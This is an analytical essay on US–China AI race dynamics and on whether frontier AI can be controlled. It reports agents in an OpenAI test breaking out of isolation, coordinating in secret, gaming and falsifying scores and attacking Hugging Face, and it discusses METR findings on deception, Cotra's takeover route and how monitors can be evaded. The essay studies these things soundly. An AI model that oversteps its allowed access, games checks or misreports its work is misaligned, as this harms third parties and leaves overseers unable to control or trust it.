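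Another of their examples shows how a state could still choose to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. To change their minds, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

The argument about war also has a gap. Katzke and Futerman treat a rival's ignorance as removing the motive to race, but it may only make racing less urgent. If China doesn't yet understand the importance of superintelligence, the United States might still hurry to finish before it does.

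Their hopes for verification look less realistic now than in 2024. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and largely separate from the economy. In 2026 the most advanced models are commercial products, and companies use them to develop the next ones. An agreement to ban superintelligence would therefore have to restrict the main business of several very valuable companies.

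The argument can also persuade only leaders who believe that AI is both powerful and dangerous. A president who thinks AI will decide the next war, but assumes that engineers can control it, sees only reasons to race. Katzke and Futerman argue against a crash programme to build a decisive weapon, but accept that the United States may seek a general technological advantage. That more ordinary competition could also lead a company to deploy AI it can't control.

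### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, turned the idea of mutual restraint into a model with explicit thresholds. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both states $C$. If state $i$ chooses safety level $s_i$ and its rival chooses $s_j$, its expected payoff is

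$$P_{\text{win}}\,[s_i-(1-s_i)C]+P_{\text{lose}}\,[s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C].$$

Pausing carries no risk of catastrophe ($s=1$), but a racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time ($s=0.85$). Racing also improves a state's chances of winning. In the main example, where the winner takes all ($W=1$) and the states are equally capable, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time.

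If a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good ($C=3$), a state can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| It races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

This is a trust dilemma, in which a state should race if it thinks its rival is more than about 52% likely to be racing. A state that wrongly believes its rival is racing could therefore start a race that neither side wants, as Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

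More generally, a state responds to a pause by pausing if

$$C>\frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q-1,$$

where $s$ is the safety level when racing, $q$ is the chance that the rival wins if both pause, and $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about who will win (0.1 in the example). For two equal states this gives a threshold of about 1.6. Below it they are in a prisoner's dilemma or something close to it. Once $C$ exceeds about 8.9, a state does better to pause even while its rival races.

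The threshold of 1.6 applies only if leaders believe in the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Most people would consider human extinction far more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But if leaders think that racing brings the same speed advantage with only a 1% chance of catastrophe, the threshold rises to about 38.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite polls, experts' warnings and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries, including China, signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Much of this shows what scientists and the American public think, and it gives little idea of what Chinese leaders believe. They also cite the American order on safety testing that Trump later revoked. (Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a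 ban on developing superintelligence.)

The model's "moratorium" is also more like a careful race than a halt, because when both states pause, one of them still wins, with a perfectly safe superintelligence. The payoff of 0.50 for mutual restraint is right only if researchers can achieve full control during the pause. A real halt would leave both states roughly where they are now, and they might value that either more or less than an even chance of winning everything.

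### When the country behind takes the bigger gamble

The thresholds change if one state is ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both pause, it pauses whatever its rival does once $C$ is above about 1.4. The rival pauses only if $C$ is above about 3.6, because it would probably lose if both paused. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival races, which raises the rival's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

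The political scientists Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe studied the same problem in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, but let the states wait and learn. Each state's knowledge grows at unpredictable moments. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the best version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

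In this model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits, but a capable and very hostile one deploys technology it doesn't fully understand, because this is its best remaining chance of winning. If that laggard catches up, the shared risk falls. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare this to a running race. Runners far behind give up and runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner. The leader may respond by deploying early too, before its rival can.

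Better safety research can also increase the danger. If it makes a powerful version of the technology somewhat safer, a state that would have waited or used a weaker version may now deploy the powerful one. Further research reliably reduces the risk only when the technology is already fairly safe.

China is a few months behind the United States in AI and can build nearly everything its rival can, so it seems more likely to be tempted to neglect safety than to give up the race. It is much less clear whether China is hostile enough to do so. Its leaders would have to see an American victory as close to a disaster, and their public plans don't suggest that they think about AI in this way yet.

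### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a way to deter such a gamble. They argued that no great power would let a rival rush to build superintelligence. A great power would first spy on the project, then corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks, and if necessary bomb its data centres. A state that expected this would have little to gain from trying. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already largely exists. To make it more stable, they suggest that states build data centres far from cities and announce in advance what they would attack.

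The proposal has an advantage over treaties because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. Sabotage has also worked without starting a war. Around 2010, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel wrecked about a thousand machines that Iran used to enrich uranium.

However, a state has to recognise a rival's dash for more powerful AI in time to stop it. Recursive self-improvement could begin in a data centre that also serves ordinary customers, which would make it harder to recognise than a missile launch. A state may act too late if it waits for clear evidence, but it may attack ordinary commerce if it acts on suspicion. Sabotage may also only delay a project, especially if its owner has copied the model to several places.

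Threats of open attack between nuclear powers are hard to believe. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a visible leap in a rival's AI might provoke a similar response. The threat is therefore more credible in a crisis than early on, when an attack would be safest.

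A state that fears sabotage also has reasons to hide its data centres, spread them out and finish quickly, which makes the race harder to monitor and leaves less time for safety. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work. At best it could make racing ahead less attractive, but it wouldn't stop a company from gradually developing dangerous AI while selling ordinary products.

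### What export controls do

The United States has also tried to slow China down by limiting its access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in overseas data centres, which the controls did not cover. On 19 November 2026 a new rule closed this gap by requiring a licence for large-scale use of this kind.

American companies have meanwhile made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that this was part of the reason the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its planned November release of a new flagship model. The chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026)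 said Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the outlook for Chinese developers as dire.

The details about Z.AI and Moonshot come from unnamed people, and it is too early to see the rule's full effect. Chinese companies are also adapting. On 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let the model match others about three or four times its size.

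A larger lead somewhat reduces the competitive pressure on the United States. In Roussel and colleagues' example, the leader would pause with much less fear of catastrophe than it would need in an even race. Export controls create extra time, but American companies can use it to move further ahead instead of pausing. Because China is behind, slowing it does little to delay the date the capability is reached unless the American companies slow down too.

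The chip controls could increase or reduce the pressure on China. With fewer chips, Chinese companies will probably build dangerous systems later, and the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that China may stop taking risks to catch up if it falls far enough behind. But if the controls leave China only slightly behind and convince its leaders that the United States wants to hold it back permanently, China becomes the capable, hostile laggard that takes the most risk. A chip shortage may also lead Chinese companies to cut safety tests, which compete with training for computing power. The reports from November describe delayed models but don't cover whether Chinese developers have become more or less careful.

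The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own advanced chips. As long as China depends on foreign chips, the United States can offer access to them in return for restraint, and inspectors could use chip sales to estimate how much computing power each side has. Both methods would be less effective if China succeeded in making its own.

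## Can today's most capable AI systems be controlled?

Competitive pressure adds to existential risk only if someone might build AI that people cannot control. Those who call AI uncontrollable may mean that current systems sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, that future systems will be too capable for today's control methods, or that no control method could ever work. These claims need different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

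### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could hack software. Each agent was a copy of a model working on a task by itself, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

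These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied the records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details from the report. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

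In a test called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one posted a request for help. Within about four hours of that first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task in the test.

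They could have submitted those answers and received full marks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers, as the first reports had suggested. (Words like "expected" describe what the agents wrote in their reasoning. They don't imply that the agents had feelings or experiences.)

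Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and joined anyway. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them took part. Their stated reasons included helping their "peers", and some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent wrote that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused, including one that wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

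The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with public models. A month later, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reported that the agents had reached systems and data that included five customer datasets, a database and some source code repositories. The agents also gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, though OpenAI said they did not affect its customers' data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

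People were slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages on a message board, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how much this mattered. Their repairs accidentally wiped the board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board by the next day. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed the activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it with the attack on Hugging Face a day later.

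### How much the break-in proves

The incident was closest to a "deviation", the mildest of the three degrees on Stix and colleagues' scale. Each company could cut off the agents' access or stop them once it had found them. The agents were pursuing a test score, and nothing in METR's findings suggests a plan to gain lasting power. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, wrote in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

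They also ran without many of the protections OpenAI gives customers, because the company wanted to measure what the models could do. Nor did OpenAI run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. It later found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely, and that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own safeguards and had improved its monitor after learning what it should have caught. METR's investigation did not cover whether the safeguards worked.

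Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to describing the agents as "rogue". They argue that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour instead of managers' decisions risk giving OpenAI a defence. The criticism is fair, because people at OpenAI decided which tests to monitor. A company in a hurry might also put off monitoring its internal tests, but OpenAI's account gives no sign that competition was the reason here.

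Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Six months before the July attack, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent altering a test so that it would pass, whereas the attack involved more than a thousand agents working together for days. Cotra writes that, compared with those earlier cases, the attack felt over 50% of the way to a complete takeover by AI.

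In Cotra's route to a takeover, agents first set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They bring newer, more capable models into it and weaken the systems that might detect it. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls how the company builds its next models. Governments and armies that depend on those models are then vulnerable too.

The agents in July took none of these steps, and "50%" expresses a feeling about how fast behaviour is changing, not a probability. But the agents developed one skill that the route requires. About 7% of the records METR examined contained actions that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests meant for the automated scorer. However, a human investigator would read the same records, so agents that wanted to fool people could use the same skill.

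The agents partly met Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control. They had the opportunity because OpenAI left them unmonitored. They had part of the capability, since they broke through several barriers that OpenAI thought were sound. The evidence is weakest for the third condition, an inclination to resist human control. The agents ignored limits that got in the way of a score, which is worrying, but METR did not find them trying to stop people from correcting them or shutting them down.

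Besides the break-in, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions incidents at Anthropic and other cases at OpenAI in which agents under test communicated through an old wiki and attacked a software repository.

METR studied agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. About 25 of the 44 incidents that METR analysed involved deception, and in five of them the agent's actions could have fooled a user who looked closely. One agent that had cheated widened the margin of error on its result to make it "look plausible".

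The same study also had reassuring findings. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, another summary of the study, reports that METR detected no cheating in most of the successful long runs and saw no sign that agents were pursuing power over the long term. Robustly sabotaging a whole company would have taken human experts months. That last finding is less reassuring after July, when hundreds of agents working together reached goals that METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

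### Checking work that people could not do themselves

Current AI systems sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, but so far people have been able to stop them. Whether people can keep doing so depends on how well control methods work on systems more capable than the people trying to control them. Developers now rely mainly on training, testing and monitoring.

Developers train a model partly by rewarding good results. If the person or program grading the results can't tell good ones from those that only look good, training rewards both. OpenAI found signs of this when it reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in. Elaborate cheating became more common as the run went on, and the training reinforced it. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased.

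Some work is easier to check than to do. For example, a computer can confirm every step of a mathematical proof that no person could have found. But nobody has a test like that for a research plan, for advice whose effects will appear in ten years, or for a huge program that may contain one deliberate flaw. To check these, a person has to follow the system's reasoning, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable.

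METR's investigation ran into this problem. The agents' records were so long that the investigators needed other AI agents to read them, and those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could and relied on much of the rest without checking it. The agents doing the analysis were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an analysing agent's description of an action did not make clear that the action was malicious or deceptive. METR noticed no lies, but could not rule out that the model had misled it.

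**Testing.** Tests can show that a system fails rarely, if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 10,000 independent trials produce no failures. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05,$$

which gives $p\approx0.0003$. A system that does a million tasks a day could then fail 300 times a day. That may be acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for attempts to escape. And the calculation means nothing if the system can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The agents in July reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score them, so this is a practical concern.

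**Monitoring.** A monitor that watches what a system does can catch failures that tests missed. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful actions, and a harmful plan needs three of them. If the misses are random, only one plan in 8,000 goes undetected. But a system that has learned which kinds of action the monitor overlooks can use only those, and then every plan may go undetected. Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on the model writing down what drives its actions. The agents in July mostly did, as far as anyone can tell, but Kapoor and Narayanan say many AI safety researchers expect future agents to learn to reason covertly.

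These methods make today's systems much safer in situations like those the developers have tried, but they can't yet show what a more capable system would do if it could get away with disobeying.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has warned about this problem for over two decades. In *The Problem*, its researchers Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will surpass human ability, that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals of its own, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. They write that if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

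The July incident supports part of this, because training did produce behaviour that OpenAI didn't want and that some agents pursued with great persistence. It does much less to show that a superintelligence's goals would be deadly. Not knowing what a system will do is different from knowing that it will do harm, and methods of control may improve along with the models. (How quickly they could improve is a separate question.)

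But a company can tell that a system is uncontrollable without settling that dispute, because an uncontrollable system might turn out to be harmless.

### Proofs that control is impossible

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) tried to settle the matter with mathematics. Its argument, which a journal published in 2021, builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever.

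If such a procedure, $H$, existed, someone could write a program $P$ that takes the text of any program and uses $H$ to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text. $P$ runs forever if $H$ predicts that the program would finish, and finishes if $H$ predicts that it would run forever. When given its own text, $P$ would do the opposite of whatever $H$ predicts, so $H$ can't exist.

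Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to safety. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program would harm people. Take any harmless program $T$ with an input $I$, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run $T$ on $I$.
2. If $T$ finishes, do something harmful.

The new program harms people exactly when $T$ finishes. A procedure that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore determine whether $T$ finishes, which Turing proved impossible in general. So no procedure can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless.

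Alfonseca and colleagues then connect this with superintelligence, which they assume could run any program a computer can run, with input as complex as the state of the world. To contain it strictly, people would have to simulate it in advance, which they consider infeasible in theory and in practice.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that works for *every* program. A developer has to verify only the system it chooses to build. Many programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints a single word and stops. The proof also allows a cautious procedure that approves only programs it can prove safe. Such a procedure would never approve a dangerous program, though it would reject many harmless ones.

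Engineers already prove that some small programs do what their specifications require. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a computer-checked proof of this for seL4, the core of an operating system. The team wrote the code, about 8,700 lines, with the proof in mind.

Nobody can prove how a frontier model will behave, because its behaviour depends on an enormous quantity of numbers set by training, not on lines of code that an engineer wrote for a reason. A proof also needs an exact definition of what to prove, and nobody has a mathematical definition of harming people. An agent that can write and run its own programs is even harder to verify, since verifying it could mean verifying whatever it might write. Its developer could limit which programs it may run, but this would make it less useful.

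The reply refutes the claim that Turing's theorem rules out safe AI, but it doesn't show that anyone can verify the systems companies are building. It also assumes that a developer will wait for a proof before going ahead, which competitors have an incentive not to do.

Full control requires justified high confidence, not certainty. Passengers board aircraft that nobody has proved safe, because engineers understand how aircraft fail and have learned from many crashes. Developers don't yet understand AI nearly as well.

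Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguishes four kinds of control in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can stop safely. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it needs no order and may take the passenger to the gym because it judges that exercise would be good for them.

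Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both complete safety and complete control. For example, the better a self-driving car is at looking after its passenger, the less control the passenger has. He also offers a paradox about explicit control. If an AI is ordered to disobey, it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying, so no AI can follow every order.

He adds that people can't fully predict what a more intelligent system will do, because if they could, they would be as intelligent as it is. He also argues that they may not understand its explanations, and that whatever they use to verify it, whether a person or a program, might itself need verifying.

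There is a trade-off between obedience and good judgement, but people can accept a compromise, as they do with doctors and pilots. The paradox shows only that some orders contradict themselves, which doesn't affect whether an off switch works. Control also doesn't require predicting everything a system will do. A chess player can't foresee the moves of a program that always wins, but can be sure that it will only move chess pieces. The player can be sure of this because the program has no way to do anything else, which was not true of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

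Yampolskiy makes a stronger case that nobody has shown that people can control advanced AI. His arguments are a reason to ask developers for evidence of control before they build such systems, even though he hasn't proved that control is impossible.

### Could ordinary engineering be enough?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think this discussion rests on a mistaken view of AI. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued that people can stay in control of it without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

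*AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would change the economy over decades, because hospitals, banks and other organisations adopt risky technology slowly. As AI improved, more and more of people's work would consist of controlling it. The paper's methods for doing this include audits, monitoring, fail-safes, formal verification and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. The paper rejected the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, and argued that what matters is how much power a system has, not how intelligent it is.

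The details of the July incident partly support them. Most of what went wrong was familiar to security engineers, including poor isolation, missing monitors and a warning that didn't reach the right people. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on computer systems, concluded in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that the main lessons were already known and that the new element was "the speed and autonomy of the operator".

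The speed of AI agents makes controls harder to engineer. The agents reached much of Hugging Face's infrastructure about a day after first reading files on one of its servers. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI is also working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

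The break-in happened during testing, before any customer had adopted the research model, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks could not have helped. The incident fits less well with another claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid AI progress, had raised the related objection that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. The group argued that the most important of these users are the AI companies themselves, which use their latest models immediately and face little regulation. It also disputes that people can stay safe by controlling AI whose goals are wrong.

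By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were calling for much bigger changes to society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that adapting to advanced AI "will require dramatic institutional change". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they still think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected. They think society should have this ability because highly capable models will be widely available whatever any one company does.

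They also doubt that AI is close to automating AI research, which is a step in Cotra's route to a takeover. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. This gap may protect people for a while, but it also means developers can't yet rely on AI to work out how to control AI.

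Much of the disagreement is about whether people will be able to learn from failures. Engineers made aircraft safe by investigating one crash after another, and OpenAI has responded to the July incident in the same way. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools in training or testing. This approach could keep working if AI improves gradually and each failure is small enough to repair. Resilience also helps with repairable failures, but it can't make up for a permanent loss of control.

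Ordinary engineering also protects people only when companies use it. OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' reasoning, and it was running them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI says the work since then has come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

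## How long would it take to achieve full control?

Published estimates of when people could control AI more capable than themselves range from 2027 to never. Most are targets or personal judgements, because nobody has a complete list of the problems left to solve. They also differ in what counts as success, from substantially reducing the risk to having high confidence before anyone builds such a system.

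### OpenAI's four-year target

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast computing power to have it work out how to align much more capable systems. To check that they could trust this automated researcher, OpenAI's staff would use other AI systems to help judge its work. They would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work, spread over the four years.

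OpenAI would count the problem as solved only once its evidence had convinced researchers in machine learning and AI safety. The four years were a deadline, not an estimate of how long the work would take. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that they wanted an ambitious goal that would still be useful if AI advanced very fast. An ambitious goal also helps with hiring, and the announcement invited people to apply. Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could make an automated researcher trustworthy, and to have that researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, leaving the last year for aligning superintelligence.

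The team of about 25 people lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never got close to its 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. One source said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

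About seven months of the original four years remain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 20 months after Leike's date for the automated alignment researcher and eight months after the deadline for solving the whole problem. OpenAI also wrote that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that improves itself and remains aligned.

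OpenAI will therefore almost certainly miss its target. Four years might have been enough if the project had received the resources it was supposed to have. The case shows that a timeline for safety research depends on a company continuing to fund the work when its products need the same chips.

### A year or two, a decade, or never

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He did not say that researchers would achieve full control in that time. His point that researchers can now learn from capable models is a good reason to think extra time would help, but it doesn't support any particular number of years.

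In an earlier essay, from April 2025, Amodei gave a longer estimate for one important tool, a hoped-for equivalent of an MRI scanner that would fully reveal what happens inside an AI model. He bet strongly that researchers would reach this within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). If developers need such a scanner before they can justify high confidence, a year or two won't be enough unless AI greatly speeds up the work.

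Amodei runs a company that could keep selling AI through a short slowdown. In November he added that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that no other belief could justify Anthropic's strategy. That is a reason to ask Amodei for more evidence, though he may still be right.

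Lifland wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (1 December 2026) that the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", even with the help AI could give with safety research. The group's *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and a co-author told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). Another co-author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time (*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*). The group has no AI product to sell, but it is best known for warning about a fast and disastrous race, so its reputation depends partly on this view.

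Amodei and Lifland disagree less than it appears from their numbers, because greatly reducing a risk is easier than making it very small. A LessWrong exchange, *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*, shows the same difference. One participant thought there might be a 15% chance that the problem is hard enough to require a pause of 10 to 30 years, and considered that enough to make Anthropic's approach look crazy. Another put the chance at about 5%, but said that even 50% wouldn't much change their strategy, because they cared more about reducing the risk from 40% to 20% than about getting it below 5%. Someone with that aim can make good use of one year, even if full control would take 30.

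Yampolskiy, an academic known for his impossibility arguments, thinks full control will never be achieved. Someone who wants justified high confidence instead of complete control can disagree with him and still expect a long wait.

Some researchers hope to make AI controllable by design instead of correcting it after training. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to let people switch them off. In 2024 Russell, Bengio, David Dalrymple and others described a system with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, an exact statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a program that checks whether the AI's behaviour will lead only to those outcomes. Control in this system means a guarantee that the outcomes will be acceptable, or at least a calculated limit on the risk that they won't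 be.

This could work first for narrow jobs such as running part of a power grid, where engineers can describe the equipment and how it can fail. A general-purpose agent would need a model of nearly everything it might affect, including people. Nobody has built a frontier system this way, so there is no credible date yet for achieving full control with this approach. Its supporters also have research programmes to fund, but Dalrymple, who directs one for the British government, has become less worried about conventional AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January he cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

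### Could AI do the safety research?

Most hopes for a short timeline rest on the idea behind OpenAI's 2023 plan. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a critical study from the British government's AI Security Institute, describe it roughly like this:

1. Build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that they aren't secretly pursuing goals of their own.
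2. Use these agents to gather evidence about whether the next, slightly more capable generation is safe.
3. Repeat this with each generation, handing over more of the research, until AI does most of it.

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, still favours this approach. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) argues that people don't need to align superintelligence themselves, but only to build a system that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They could check its work because it would be in their own field, and Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluating such work is easier than producing it. In January he considered this automated researcher "in sight". Claude was already writing almost all of Anthropic's research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts.

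How much time this saves depends on how long the checking takes. If AI does a share $f$ of the work almost instantly, and people check it in a fraction $c$ of the time they would have needed to do it, research speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+cf}.$$

Research goes 100 times faster if 99% of the work is automated and none of it is checked, but only about nine times faster if checking the work takes a tenth as long as doing it.

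Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported a test on a small version of the problem of supervising a more capable system. A strong model was trained on a weaker model's imperfect answers. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 100% meant that it did as well as it could. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% after five more days, with a combined 800 hours of work and a cost of about $18,000.

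The best method also scored 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, but the second-best made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents had cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified such entries.

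In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a broader test on ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's rules. For each failure, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip and was scored on three to five public tests. The experimenters rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks. They also hid one safety test from the agents. On that test, the model retrained with the top-scoring method did better than the original model for all ten failures.

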